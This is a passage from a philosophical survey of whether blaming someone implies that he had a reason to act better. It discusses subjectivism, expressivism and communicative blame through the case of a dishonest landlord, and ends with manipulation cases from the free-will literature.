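But suppose a man is furious with his sister for marrying outside their religion. He accepts norms on which his fury makes sense, and he defends them fluently. As Nye points out, people have coherently thought it blameworthy to swear, to clone organisms or to neglect religious practices. Most of us would say that the brother's blame isn't legitimate, and we could add without contradiction that he accepts his norms and can defend them. So "legitimate" must mean more than that the blamer accepts and can defend his norms.

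Gibbard can explain this. He takes from G. E. Moore the point that if we define "better" as "containing more happiness", we can no longer use the word to ask whether to favour happiness. Likewise, if we define "legitimate" by the blamer's norms, we can't use it to ask whether those norms are any good. On an expressivist view, someone who calls the tenant's blame legitimate is endorsing it by norms that he himself accepts. The word adds this endorsement, which doesn't require an objective fact. A realist will say that the endorsement could be mistaken. The expressivist agrees, since he can imagine reconsidering and rejecting it.

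The phrase "can defend" also doesn't specify who must accept the defence. Blackburn's quasi-realist defends our horror at the Holocaust partly by saying that sharing it is our best protection against future atrocities. That is a good reason to encourage the horror, but it shows only that the feeling is useful, and the tenants want to know whether the landlord deserves their anger. They can argue that he knew what he was doing to them and did it anyway. Most of their neighbours will accept this, but the landlord won't. If blame were legitimate only when we could persuade the wrongdoer, people could exempt themselves from it by caring about less and less.

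Nevertheless, legitimate resentment may require that the wrongdoer have a reason to stop. Ayars, in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, discusses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who is stepping on your broken toe. You resent this rather than merely disliking it, and in resenting it you suppose that he should stop, and hence that he has a reason to. Gibbard can say that this supposition is true of the landlord, but Street has to say that it is false. If resentment always involves the supposition, then on Street's view the tenants' resentment rests on a mistake.

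## 2006 to 2023: does blame imply a reason to act otherwise?

Gibbard thought that blame commits us to a claim about the wrongdoer's reasons. He argued in 1990 that if I judge that an action fully makes sense for someone, I don't rule out doing it myself in exactly the same circumstances. It would then be odd to be angry with him for it. In a passage that Samuel Mason discusses, Gibbard finds anger incoherent alongside the thought "If I am in his shoes let me do the same". Guilt seems just as incoherent in someone who would take the same opportunity again.

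Suppose a woman is furious with a colleague for walking out of a meeting, and then learns he had just heard that his daughter was in hospital. She would have walked out too, so her anger fades, or begins to look silly to her. This fits Gibbard's remark, but the fact that the colleague did nothing wrong would explain the change equally well. A proper test needs an act that is wrong even though the agent had good enough reasons for it.

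Mason also points out that an emotion can be incoherent for a particular person to feel without being unfitting. Someone who resents a man for something she admits she would have done herself could stop resenting him, but she could also decide that neither of them should do it, and coherence alone doesn't determine which attitude she should give up.

Gibbard's remark is still awkward for a tenant who accepts subjectivism about reasons. She has to say that cheating makes sense for a man with the landlord's concerns and would make sense for her if she shared them, and she can only hope that she never does.

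### Answering for what one did

A review of Stephen Darwall's 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* illustrates the book's main idea with a promise. If you delivered ten guns to me yesterday and I promised you ten pounds of butter in return, I have a good reason to bring the butter, but you also have the authority to demand it, and I am accountable to you. Darwall thinks all moral obligation involves this kind of authority and accountability.

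On Darwall's view, to blame someone is to demand of him, at least in thought, that he take responsibility for what he did. He can meet the demand by justifying himself. If he convinces us that he had weighty enough reasons, he has answered for his action, and Darwall (2017) claims in *What Are Moral Reasons?* that we can't then intelligibly go on blaming him.

Darwall makes this claim about blame, but not about every kind of criticism. He gives the example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti. We may think less of Gauguin for going and still grant that the prospect of great art gave him sufficient reason to go. If we blame him, we have to deny that it did. So a subjectivist who agrees with Darwall can't blame the landlord but can think badly of him, which is roughly what Harman and Williams allowed.

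Suppose, though, that the landlord gives the answer subjectivism suggests and tells the tenants that he had no reason to treat them better, because he doesn't care about them and never would. They would hear this as a confession, when they wanted a justification they could accept, such as that he had spent the deposits on a boiler that was about to explode. A subjectivist could therefore agree that a good justification defeats blame, but add that she means something else by a reason. Darwall would disagree, because he thinks that in blaming the landlord, the tenants take a stand on what he had reason to do all things considered, not just from the moral point of view.

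Douglas Portmore's argument for the principle, which Mason sets out, is about fairness. In outline:

1. A person is blameworthy for an act only if he was able to respond properly to the relevant reasons.
2. If he had sufficient reason for the act, then using this ability perfectly could have led him to do it.
3. It is unjust to hold someone responsible because he has an ability, and then blame him for doing what he could have done by using it perfectly.
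4. So nobody is blameworthy for doing what he had sufficient reason to do.

Suppose a man can avoid a minor embarrassment only by telling a small lie, and has sufficient reason either to tell it or not to. If he sees this correctly and lies, blaming him seems unfair because he made no mistake. If subjectivism is true, the landlord can defend his fraud in the same way, because he worked out what would serve his concerns and did it. Philosophers such as Talbert will deny that blame is unfair when someone made no mistake. They think that contempt for other people is enough for blame, so they never based the landlord's blameworthiness on his ability to reason well.

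### The mother who hides her son

Mason takes no side on whether people always have decisive reason not to act wrongly, but he objects that arguments like Gibbard's and Portmore's assume they do. He tests these arguments on a case from Susan Wolf, in which a woman's son has committed a serious crime. She can hide him from the police, but then an innocent man will go to prison. She hides him. A few years later the truth comes out, and the innocent man, now free, demands an apology. She tells him she is sorry and that she wronged him. She would have done anything to keep him out of prison except give up her son, and she would make the same choice again.

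Many people think a full apology includes a commitment not to repeat the act, even under the same conditions. If so, and if guilt moves people to apologise, perhaps guilt fits only acts a person had decisive reason to avoid. This would turn Gibbard's remark into an argument. Mason replies that we can't tell whether the mother's apology is full until we know whether she had sufficient reason to hide her son. If she didn't, she hasn't faced up to how badly she acted. If she did, she has given the man's suffering the importance it had. Her apology also withdraws the suggestion that he didn't matter, and gives him some ground for trusting her again, though perhaps not where her son is concerned.

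Mason replies to Portmore that the man, as well as the mother, has a complaint about fairness. If she reasoned perfectly, she can object to being blamed. But if nobody blames her, and she doesn't blame herself, the man has to bear the whole burden of what she did to him. Mason thinks that his interest in an apology and compensation, together with other people's interest in restoring trust, makes it just to blame her.

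This reply is weaker than the one about apologies. A crowd may have a strong interest in blaming a scapegoat, but that doesn't make the scapegoat blameworthy. Mason answers that the mother, unlike a scapegoat, actually did something wrong. But people can owe compensation without being blameworthy, like someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to stop a fire. So the man's claim to compensation doesn't show that he is also entitled to resent her.

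Mason does accept that people always have *strong* reasons not to act wrongly, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh them. Guilt moves people to make amends, and Mason thinks that making amends requires them to admit that they had strong reasons not to do what they did. Nobody can sincerely apologise for a serious wrong while regarding it as trivial. Gauguin, for example, could not sincerely apologise for being a bad husband and father if he thought this unimportant. Mason concludes that guilt fits only people who had strong reasons not to act as they did. The same goes for resentment, since people who resent a wrongdoer want him to feel guilty and make amends.

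We can then blame the mother, who had strong reasons not to let an innocent man go to prison. But even with this weaker principle, subjectivists can't blame the landlord, who on their view had no strong reason to be honest.

They might question what Mason says about apologies. Suppose a serious illness, rather than any reasoning, changes the landlord. He returns the deposits and tells the tenants that he treated them as if they were nothing and is ashamed of it. He is also a subjectivist, so he privately believes that his former self had no reason to act differently. His apology still seems sincere, and it shows the tenants that they matter to him now. If he told them his theory of reasons, they would probably think he was making excuses, which supports Mason. But they might think so only because "I had no reason to treat you better" sounds like "your hardship didn't matter", which he no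 longer believes.

### Clever wrongdoers

Vogelstein (2013), in *Moral normativity*, argues for a link between wrongdoing and reasons without relying on blame. Some people might never feel resentment and only pity wrongdoers for having lost their way, but they could still criticise them. Vogelstein holds that criticising a person involves something like losing respect for her because she has failed to follow her best reasons. He concludes that, since wrongdoers are open to criticism, moral facts give every moral agent reasons.

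It isn't clear that this is why we lose respect for wrongdoers. Strandberg imagines a burglar, Betty, who breaks into Anne's house and beats her so badly that the damage lasts for life. Anne later learns that Betty planned the attack carefully and worked out the most efficient way to overcome her resistance. If part of Anne's complaint were that Betty had reasoned badly, this news should make her less resentful, but she would more likely resent Betty just as much, or more. If she instead learned that Betty had planned sloppily and nearly failed, she might think Betty incompetent, but she wouldn't resent her more.

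Reproaches work similarly. Ada lends her friend Bertie money she can hardly spare, and he doesn't repay it. She then discovers that he had thought carefully about whom to borrow from, so that he could put off repayment without an unpleasant scene. She would see no point in telling him to think harder next time, but she might well tell him that he had behaved rottenly.

Strandberg finds it hard to deny that, at least in standard cases, people we can blame had a reason to act better. His cases count against combining this principle with another popular idea, that someone who has a strong enough reason would be moved by it if he were rational and knew the facts. Together they imply that every blameworthy person is also irrational. Strandberg would sooner give up the second idea, and he describes two ways to do it. One is to treat rationality as mere coherence among a person's attitudes, with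 no necessary connection to reasons. The other is to say that some reasons make an act rational without making it irrational to do otherwise. If moral reasons are like this, the landlord can ignore a strong reason to be honest without being irrational.

This would spare us from calling the landlord irrational, which Williams thought was bluff. But it doesn't help subjectivists, because on most versions of their theory, reasons depend on what the agent would want if he were well informed and deliberating properly. Strandberg admits that there is also a difficulty about weight. If the landlord's desire for money rationally requires him to keep the deposits, and the tenants' hardship merely permits him to return them, we need a way to compare the two before we can say that he had most reason to return them.

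### Subjectivists who want to go on blaming

Mark Schroeder tried to derive reasons for people like the landlord from the desires they already have. In his 2007 book *Slaves of the Passions*, he holds that a fact gives someone a reason to act if it helps explain why the act would promote one of his desires. The act need only make what he wants slightly more likely. On this view, almost any desire supplies some reason to help a person in need. For example, a tenant who is short of money will be especially grateful to get her deposit back, and she may recommend the landlord to a friend who can afford a high rent.

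This may look like the wrong kind of reason, since it depends on the landlord's greed. Schroeder can answer that the tenant's need is the reason, and that the landlord's desire for money only explains why it is a reason for him. The greater problem is that the landlord's reason would be far too weak for blame, even on Mason's version of the principle, if a reason's strength depended only on the strength of the desire behind it and the act's chance of satisfying that desire. A remote chance of a new tenant counts for very little against money in hand.

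Schroeder denies that weight works like this. He thinks a reason is weighty if it is correct to give it a lot of weight in deliberation. He hopes to explain why this is correct by appealing to reasons that everyone who deliberates has, whatever they want. If he succeeds, the tenant's need could weigh heavily for the landlord. But most of the landlord's desires favour ignoring it, and it isn't obvious why reasons that every deliberator shares would favour the tenant. Sobel rejects this solution. In *Subjectivism and Blame* he assumes that subjectivism leaves some rational people with no reason at all to be moral.

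Sobel is just as doubtful about Williams's suggestion that blame can give a wrongdoer the reason he lacked. Russ Shafer-Landau had objected that Williams was thinking only of blame that people express. Sobel finds this too sweeping, because Williams wrote that we stop *thinking* blame appropriate to people who are beyond the pale. Sobel objects instead that some of Williams's key arguments could justify only blame directed at the wrongdoer. If a tenant denounced the landlord in public, she might also warn other landlords who care about their reputations. But private blame warns nobody, and even her public blame would imply that the landlord had a reason to act better, which Williams had to regard as false or incoherent.

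Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value* includes a longer defence of subjectivism. He considers it widely intuitive that everyone has significant reason not to do certain nasty things, such as harming a child out of anger, and thinks subjectivists should fear this objection more than any other. Asarnow counts fifteen replies in *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*. Some aim to show that almost everyone does have a reason to be decent, because almost everyone has altruistic desires or stands to gain from decency. The others try to explain away the intuition about the remaining few. Perhaps we tacitly assume that bad people will be punished, in this life or the next. Perhaps people who have reason to be moral come to mind more easily than people who don't. Or perhaps we confuse the thought that an act is wrong with the thought that the agent has a reason not to do it.

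Asarnow finds the replies about ordinary people persuasive. He is less impressed by the attempts to explain the intuition away, because he still has it even when he is careful to avoid the mistakes Sobel describes. He also thinks people who infer reasons from wrongness may not be confused, because many philosophers believe that wrongness entails reasons.

If people like the landlord are as rare as Sobel thinks, and blame requires only some reason to act better, subjectivists can still blame nearly everyone others blame. They will have to excuse many more people if blame requires strong or decisive reasons, because a man with a faint wish to be kind has some reason to return a deposit but may have far more reason to keep it.

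Sobel's main argument for subjectivism, which concerns taste, also leaves room for a compromise. A person's reason to choose one flavour of ice cream over another seems to depend on which she likes, and Sobel argues that theories basing all reasons on objective value can't explain this. Asarnow replies that some reasons could depend on what we like while others, such as the reason not to harm children, do not. Anyone who takes this view can explain reasons based on taste and still blame the landlord.

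### Sad but true

Kate Manne's 2014 paper "Internalism about reasons: sad but true" defends a view close to Williams's. Following Strawson, she distinguishes reasoning with a person from managing him. She suggests that someone's reasons to act are the considerations we could properly offer him in an ideal version of reasoning with him about what to do. If we know that he still wouldn't want to do something after we had talked it through exhaustively, then we stop reasoning with him if we keep urging it. It follows that the landlord has no reason to be honest. Manne presumably calls this sad because there may be people to whom we could never give a reason to treat us decently.

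Manne's and Darwall's views together have an uncomfortable consequence. If we can blame only people we can reason with, and nobody can reason with the landlord about honesty, then the tenants can fight him but can't blame him for being dishonest. Yet people often keep blaming someone after they have given up reasoning with him, as they did with Robert Harris, the murderer Watson described. Manne may be right about what it takes to advise someone, but it doesn't follow that resenting him requires the same thing.

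### Would the landlord have to value his tenants?

Julia Markovits doesn't think that we have to accept the sad conclusion. Her 2014 book *Moral Reason* develops the amoralism objection at length, but she shares the subjectivists' belief that a person's reasons must answer to what that person cares about. She tries to show that anyone who thinks this through will have to value other people. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, divides her argument into four steps:

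1. What I value after deliberating rationally gives me reasons.
2. I have to explain why my valuing something has this power.
3. It isn't a good enough explanation that each person's rational values give reasons to that person.
4. The only coherent explanation is that I am valuable, and that what valuable beings rationally value is itself valuable. Other people are valuable in the same way, so what they rationally value gives me reasons too.

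If this works, the landlord's indifference is incoherent, and the tenants' concerns give him reasons whether or not he cares about them. In Markovits's words, "things matter only because they matter to us, and we matter". On this view, we could blame him while accepting both that reasons depend on the agent's point of view and that blame implies reasons.

Sobel thinks the argument depends on using "incoherent" in two senses. Markovits imagines someone who says he has reason to eat pomegranates because he values eating them, and reason to play Parcheesi because he values playing it, with nothing connecting the two reasons. She finds this arbitrary. Sobel replies that an untidy set of values needn't contain a contradiction. In any case, the subjectivist does connect the two reasons, by the general principle that what someone rationally values gives that person reasons.

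Markovits therefore has to rule out this principle, and her third step is meant to do so. It holds that strangers must be able to recognise a genuine reason as one. But the landlord can recognise other people's reasons. He can tell his tenants that they have every reason to sue him, since they want their money back, just as he has every reason to keep it. Markovits suspects that we can see a parent's reason to help her own child only if we think it valuable, from anyone's point of view, that parents help their children. Sobel points out that she offers this only as a suspicion, and that subjectivists seem to recognise such reasons without holding that view.

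She also imagines a man who cares only about collecting stamps and dismisses most other people's sense of what is valuable. Sobel agrees that it would be dogmatic to think that one's own values give everybody reasons and other people's values don't. But a subjectivist doesn't think this, because he treats everyone's rational values alike. So the landlord seems consistent, at least if he expects no more from other people than he gives them.

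This condition may be hard for him to meet. Suppose a plumber as indifferent as he is cheats him, and the landlord resents it. If resentment implies that the wrongdoer had a reason to act better, the landlord has to believe that his own interests gave the plumber a reason, even though the plumber doesn't care about them. He can then hardly deny that the tenants' interests give *him* a reason. A supporter of Markovits could use the principle in this way against any amoralist who resents being cheated, but not against one who merely dislikes losing money.

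### Rejecting the premise on purpose

In *Revisionist Responses to the Amoralism Objection*, Christopher Cowie replies to Markovits that her objection relies on a verdict that Foot, Harman and Williams had already rejected on moral grounds. Markovits thinks a special, focused kind of blame is appropriate for Hitler. But Harman had considered nearly the same case and refused to say that Hitler ought to have acted otherwise. Markovits therefore can't use our verdict on Hitler against Harman without more argument.

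Some of these moral grounds concern how people use claims about reasons. Following Nietzsche, Williams thought that people who wish to punish a wrongdoer, or to make him atone, can make that wish look legitimate by claiming that he had a reason to act otherwise, even when he could never have recognised it. A tenant who understood this might still want her deposit back and think her landlord a horrible man, but she would be more suspicious of her wish to see him suffer. Skorupski thought that attributing moral reasons to everyone shows them respect, but Cowie doubts that this is the kind of respect most worth having.

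Cowie admits that the revisionists' position may depend on how people behave. The philosopher John Doris has argued from psychological research that ordinary adults may often be in circumstances where, like the legally insane, they can't properly appreciate what matters. If so, Williams's hard cases may be common, and may include decent people under the wrong sort of pressure. Someone who already thinks we blame too much could welcome this result. But it would also make subjectivism conflict with many more of our everyday judgements and undermine Sobel's defence, which relies on such cases being extremely rare.

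## 2016 to 2025: blame that tries to give the wrongdoer a reason

Williams thought that blame can sometimes give a wrongdoer a reason he lacked, and Sobel doubted that this could justify blaming him. Several philosophers have since looked again at what happens between two people when one blames the other. Their accounts treat people who might change their minds differently from people who never will. Suppose the landlord has a brother who also keeps his tenants' deposits, but whose values are less settled. The brother likes to think of himself as a shrewd businessman and as someone who looks after people, and he has never worked out what to do when he can't be both.

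### Making someone sorry

Fricker (2016), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, explains communicative blame, in which you let a wrongdoer know, with feeling, that he is at fault. Fricker thinks the point of this is to bring him to remorse, which she understands as a painful grasp of the wrong he did. In her example, your neighbours promised to walk your dog while you were away for the weekend, but didn't bother. You may shout at them or pointedly ignore them. Either way, it isn't enough if they are sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants. Blame can have this point even if you aren't thinking of it when you shout, just as a warning has a point whatever the speaker is thinking.

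If the neighbours feel remorse, they now see the neglected dog more nearly as you do. But the blamer can also change her mind. If a woman accuses her closest friend of disloyalty, he may reply that she is being pompous and that he is entitled to his own opinions, and she may end up agreeing.

For wrongdoers who saw no reason to act better, Fricker relies on Williams's mechanism, in which they question what they did because they want the blamer's respect. This might well work on the brother, who would hate a tenant to think him heartless. Fricker also cites psychological evidence that people can feel bad and correct their behaviour when someone confronts them, even about racism.

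She regards people like the landlord as exceptions. If blame only makes someone more stubborn, she suggests leaving out the accusation and telling him how his behaviour affected you. The landlord already knows how his behaviour affects his tenants and doesn't mind. They can still discuss him with the neighbours or blame him silently, just as we can keep a warning to ourselves when we know the other person will never understand it. In another of her examples, two friends listening to the news disagree about whether the management or the union leaders are to blame for a lorry drivers' strike in France. Nobody who can hear them has anything to feel remorse about, but each friend is trying to persuade the other.

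This explains why blame is useful, but it doesn't show that the landlord is blameworthy. Fricker holds that he is blameworthy only if we could reasonably have expected him to act better, to know the relevant facts and to understand their moral significance. He knows what he is doing to his tenants, and he could stop. But Wieland and Vanderveen dispute whether we can reasonably expect decency from a man who cares nothing for it.

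Fricker herself worries about blame as a form of social power. A father who believes that girls shouldn't be educated may blame his daughter for wanting to study. If she cares what he thinks of her, she may come to share his reasons. The mechanism works as well for him as it does for the tenants, so anyone who justifies blame by this mechanism also has to show that the reasons it spreads are good.

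### Accusing someone who isn't listening

According to Fricker's (2025) draft lecture *Minimalist Blame*, people who blame someone communicate a judgement that he is at fault, made from what she calls the Active Accusatory Stance. This stance is a loose set of dispositions, such as to confront the person, avoid him, or ask how he could have done it. Without it, the judgement isn't blame. For example, a woman reading on a crowded bus may notice that a passenger hasn't offered his seat to someone who needs it, and go back to her book. She thinks he is at fault, but she isn't accusing him.

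In 2016 Fricker assumed that communicative blame needs some emotion to get the wrongdoer's attention. She now thinks an accusation can sting without any. For example, someone who reads about corruption in a distant country may coolly blame the king rather than the prime minister. Fricker also denies that blame is a kind of protest, because someone can blame in silence, but a friend who stays at home full of outrage hasn't joined the protest.

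On this definition, people can blame a wrongdoer who never hears the accusation or could never accept it, and they needn't think he had a reason to act otherwise. So the tenants can blame the landlord, even after his death. But Fricker thinks that blame which its target never senses may be "largely a waste of energy", because it can't lead to a shared understanding. She would like us to give up styles of blame, such as vengeful blame, that don't aim at one. The tenants have little hope of reaching an understanding with the landlord, so on her view they may gain very little by blaming him.

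She adds that communicative blame doesn't require anyone to deserve harm, because seeing the truth about what he did can't harm a person, even if the remorse hurts a great deal. Expressivists can agree if they are entitled to talk about moral truth at all, but error theorists can't, because they think there is no such truth to see and that remorse is pain caused by a mistake.

### Margaret and Henry

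Bagley objects to Fricker's use of Williams's mechanism. If the brother could already reach the right conclusion by sound deliberation, a tenant's disapproval only gives him an incentive to think, as a promise of ice cream might. If he couldn't, her disapproval changes him the way a bump on the head might. Either way, her communicating her point to him isn't what makes him see it.

The objection belongs to a more general dilemma about what Bagley calls addressed blame. Someone who addresses blame to a wrongdoer is hostile to him, but also cares whether he recognises what he did. The dilemma runs roughly as follows:

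1. Either sound deliberation from his present concerns would lead the wrongdoer to see what was wrong with his act, or it wouldn't.
2. If it would, he has made a mistake in his thinking. We could give him the facts or help him control himself, so hostility seems unnecessary.
3. If it wouldn't, he is one of Williams's hard cases. He can't give us the recognition we want, so it makes no sense to go on caring about it.
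4. So either the hostility or the concern is out of place.

To support the second step, Bagley points out that we easily forgive a friend who breaks a promise because he is exhausted. We are angrier with a friend who breaks one deliberately, even if his reasoning was faultless. On the third step, Bagley thinks that a tenant who goes on being hurt by the landlord's indifference, knowing it will never change, gives the landlord a kind of power over her. It would be healthier to despise him or have nothing more to do with him. She can still express her outrage to other people, or defy him for the sake of her self-respect.

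Yet people do combine hostility with concern. Bagley's example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret asks her husband, Henry Wilcox, to let her and her sister Helen spend Helen's last night in England at a cottage that had belonged to his first wife. He refuses because Helen has had an affair. But Henry was unfaithful to his first wife, and Margaret has forgiven him. She seizes his hands and cries, "You shall see the connection if it kills you, Henry!" Henry stammers that the two cases are different, though at first he can't say how. Then he accuses her of blackmail. Margaret lets go of his hands. She is no longer angry, and when she next sees him, she tells him that she is leaving.

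Bagley contrasts her anger with that of Walter Sobchak in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Walter smashes up a car to show a teenager, Larry, what happens to people who steal from him. He gives Larry a reason not to steal by making Larry afraid of him. Bagley calls this punitive blame. Its hostility isn't puzzling, because the blame works only if Larry dislikes being its target.

He thinks Williams's mechanism, which relies on the desire for respect, is closer to Walter's method than it seems. A boy may wear his school's colours because he can't bear to disappoint the star quarterback, though he sees no other point in wearing them. For the same reason, we tend to feel insulted when someone says, "If I'd known it bothered you so much, I wouldn't have done it." The speaker is offering to accommodate our feelings without admitting that our complaint was justified. Margaret tells Henry not to repent,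 because she has no use for repentance meant only to keep the peace at home.

Punitive blame could work on both landlords. If the tenants made enough trouble, even the landlord who doesn't care about them would have a reason to return their deposits. But he would return them to avoid trouble, and the tenants would still not matter to him.

### Unsettled values

Bagley responds to the dilemma by rejecting its first step. He says that a person's values are sometimes too vague for there to be a fact about what that person would conclude. He compares this with one theory of vague words, on which there are many ways to make "bald" precise. Captain Picard of *Star Trek* is bald on all of them, Captain Kirk on none, and Joe Biden on only some.

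We can treat the tenants' hardship similarly, by considering all the acceptable ways of making a man's values more precise:

- If it counts heavily on all of them, he had a strong reason to return the deposits and failed to respond to it.
- If it counts heavily on none of them, he is a hard case.
- If it counts heavily on some but not others, it is unsettled whether he had a strong reason.

An acceptable way must fit what he already values and not add anything unconnected to it. The landlord is a hard case. His brother's values could develop in either direction.

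People rarely settle their values before they act. Bagley thinks they often respond first and make sense of the response later, much as improvising musicians find out what they want to express as they play. Margaret's demand repels Henry, and he then decides that his authority as owner and husband matters more than the similarity between his case and Helen's. Bagley doesn't call this a rationalisation, because there is not yet any truth about Henry's values for him to misrepresent. Henry has just quarrelled with his driver and is probably hungry. In a better mood, he might have given way to Margaret, and that would have been equally true to his values.

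This explains how a tenant can be both hostile to the brother and concerned about what he thinks. She has grounds to hope that he will see her point, because he has a way to see it, but he also has a way to dismiss it, so she can't treat the theft of her deposit as a slip. In her anger, she invites him to see things as she does and warns him that she will turn against him if he won't. She doesn't need a theory about his values, so long as she can't reasonably rule out that they are unsettled, so she can address the same anger to the landlord until she knows him better. After that, Bagley would advise contempt, or a complaint to somebody else. He suggests that if hard cases merit resentment at all, it is because they lack reasons they ought to have from the point of view of the people who share the resentment.

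This improves on Williams's account, because the tenant can give the brother a reason without frightening him or pretending that he already had it. But Bagley also holds that the wrongdoer "may or may not turn out to have had a reason", depending on how he responds. If the brother gives in, it turns out that he had a strong reason to return the deposit all along, and if he refuses, it turns out that he didn't. It seems odd that he could weaken the tenant's complaint about last year by refusing to listen to it today. Bagley can reply that he would only exchange her anger for her contempt, which is worse. Still, until the brother responds, a subjectivist who thinks that people are blameworthy only if they had strong reasons to act better couldn't say that he was blameworthy, only that he might turn out to have been.

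### Anger without an open question

De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, accepts most of this but denies that it explains hostility. For example, he is ready to oppose anyone who hurts his daughter, and he can't rule out that you will, but that doesn't justify his being hostile to you now. If it is an open question whether Henry's values are bad, they may also be good, so Margaret has no more reason to be hostile than to be kind. She also doesn't sound as if she considers the question open, since she calls her husband stupid, hypocritical and cruel.

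De Mesel thinks Margaret is making a claim about Henry's values, and that he can respond to it, as a defendant can appeal. She believes his values make their relationship impossible, and this belief justifies her hostility. But she isn't certain, so it still makes sense for her to care about his answer. Once she is certain, she stops caring and is no longer hostile, because hostility is a way of being emotionally engaged with someone.

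De Mesel's reading fits the scene better, and it changes the relation between blame and reasons. On this reading, Margaret's hostility rests partly on the belief that no sound deliberation would lead Henry to see her point. So a tenant could be angry with the landlord because she believes he had no internal reason to treat her better. Williams thought that the same belief should make us give up this kind of blame.

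However, the tenant can be angry in this way only while she has some doubt. The better she knows the landlord, the less fitting her hostility becomes, until she is as cool as Margaret. Some people lose their anger this way, but many stay furious with those they are sure will never be sorry, and it isn't obvious that they are making a mistake. De Mesel offers his explanation of this cooler blame only tentatively. He also mentions psychopaths, whose values would seem to justify hostility, and replies that people who object to hostility towards them usually think that psychopaths aren't responsible, whereas Margaret thinks that Henry has refused to see the connection. The landlord is also capable of understanding his tenants, so they can say that he has refused too.

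### Blame as a practice

Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, thinks that Williams's appeal to proleptic blame fails, and that we should look at the practice of blame rather than its function. On her view, the practice doesn't depend on a claim about the wrongdoer's reasons. We can then agree with Williams about reasons and go on blaming everyone we ordinarily blame. The tenants may resent both brothers without first finding out how settled either man's values are.

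This result is much simpler than Bagley's or De Mesel's, and it is closer to what most people think about the landlord. But people have also had practices of blaming witches and scapegoats, so the fact that we blame someone can't be what makes him blameworthy. The landlord's contempt for his tenants could be what makes him blameworthy, in which case the position is close to that of philosophers who think ill will is enough for blame. Darwall would still object that blaming someone means taking a stand on what he had reason to do.

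### Can blame be useful and sincere?

If blame is useful, perhaps an anti-realist could simply blame people because it works. Queloz, in *The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame*, argues that this would defeat the purpose. He imagines a society whose members blame one another only as a way of improving behaviour. Grunting at a man who tortures kittens won't do, because he may just wait until nobody is looking. The blamer has to point to what is wrong with torturing them. She could do this hypocritically, without caring about kittens herself. The difficulty lies with the man she blames:

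1. Blame normally makes him more responsive to a moral reason only if he thinks it justified. Otherwise, it merely intimidates him or makes him resentful.
2. He can't think it justified just because it makes him more responsive. Before he has come to care about the kittens, it hasn't yet worked.
3. Once he does care, he sees their suffering as what justified the blame, so he no longer needs to appeal to its usefulness.

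Since everyone who blames is sometimes blamed, blame works only in a community whose members think, at least some of the time, that wrongdoers deserve it. Queloz concludes that the usefulness of blame explains why we blame people for moral reasons, but doesn't justify doing so. He disagrees with Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas, who justify blame by its effects. He thinks that a tenant who accepted their view and reflected on it would come to see her moral reasons as a useful pretence, and would no longer be moved by them.

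An expressivist can adopt this account almost unchanged. She blames the landlord because he treats people as if they were nothing. She can add that communities need people to respond this way, an explanation that is compatible with her reason. Her blame may be justified even if it has no effect on the landlord, because its justification doesn't depend on its effect. It may well affect the brother, provided she is thinking about what he did to her and not about how to manage him.

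The account doesn't help an error theorist. Queloz shows that blame depends on people believing in moral reasons, but doesn't show that those beliefs are true. The account also raises a problem for fictionalists, who hoped to keep blame as a useful story. If the brother has to think that the tenant's blame is justified before it can change him, it will probably work less well once they both regard it as make-believe.

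It also doesn't help subjectivists about reasons who think that blaming someone implies he had a reason to act otherwise. They still can't sincerely blame the landlord, even if blaming him would be useful, but they can be angry with the brother and hope that he turns out to have had such a reason.

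## 1971 to today: people whose values were implanted by others

People can argue about whether the landlord had a reason to treat his tenants better without asking how he became so greedy. But suppose again that his business partner secretly hypnotised him into caring about nothing except the rent. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought someone could be fully responsible for what he did even after such treatment. From 1971 on, he held that responsibility depends on how a person's desires fit together when he acts, regardless of where they came from.

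*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) explains Frankfurt's idea that people, unlike animals, have desires about their desires. A woman may want both to exercise and to lie on the sofa, and she may wish that the desire to exercise would move her to act. Frankfurt called this wish a second-order desire. On his view, she acts of her own free will if she is free to decide which desire moves her and she acts on the one she chooses.

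Frankfurt thought that blame depends on whether a person wants to be moved by the desire he acts on. He imagined a drug addict who can't resist his craving but is happy to have it. This man has made the craving his own, so he may be to blame for taking the drug. An addict who hates her craving may simply be its victim. The landlord is like the happy addict, except that he could stop cheating if he wanted to.

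Frankfurt saw that his view allowed one person to be responsible for another's having free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza found such a view implausible, because a brainwasher could implant approval of a desire along with the desire itself. The partner could make the landlord greedy and also make him glad to be greedy.

### Chuck and Sally

To illustrate this worry, the American philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two killers, whom De Marco and Cyr describe in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). One of them, Chuck, enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but sometimes felt guilty about it. He admired people who do as they please, so he set out to get rid of his scruples and succeeded. Now he enjoys killing people, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

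Sweet Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, but left her memory alone. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, though she never liked him. She thinks it over, finds that it fits everything she now values, and kills him that afternoon.

Both killers wholeheartedly approve of the desire that moves them, so Frankfurt has to treat them alike. Many people feel that Chuck is responsible for killing Don but Sally isn't responsible for killing George. Mele concludes that responsibility depends partly on how people came to have their values.

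### Professor Plum

Another American philosopher, Derk Pereboom, used cases of manipulation for a more ambitious attack on compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes fix everything they do. Richard Taylor had attacked compatibilists in a similar way in 1963. He imagined a physiologist who gives him volitions by pressing buttons, including the volition to pull a trigger, and called this "the perfect description of a puppet".

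Pereboom published the first version of his argument in 1995, according to Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*. It has four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises them roughly like this:

- Radio control: neuroscientists created Plum and produce his every state of mind, moment by moment, with something like a radio.
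- Programming: neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but can no longer control him directly.
- Training: Plum's family and community made him equally selfish when he was too young to resist.
- Ordinary life: Plum grew up normally and is just as selfish, and determinism is true.

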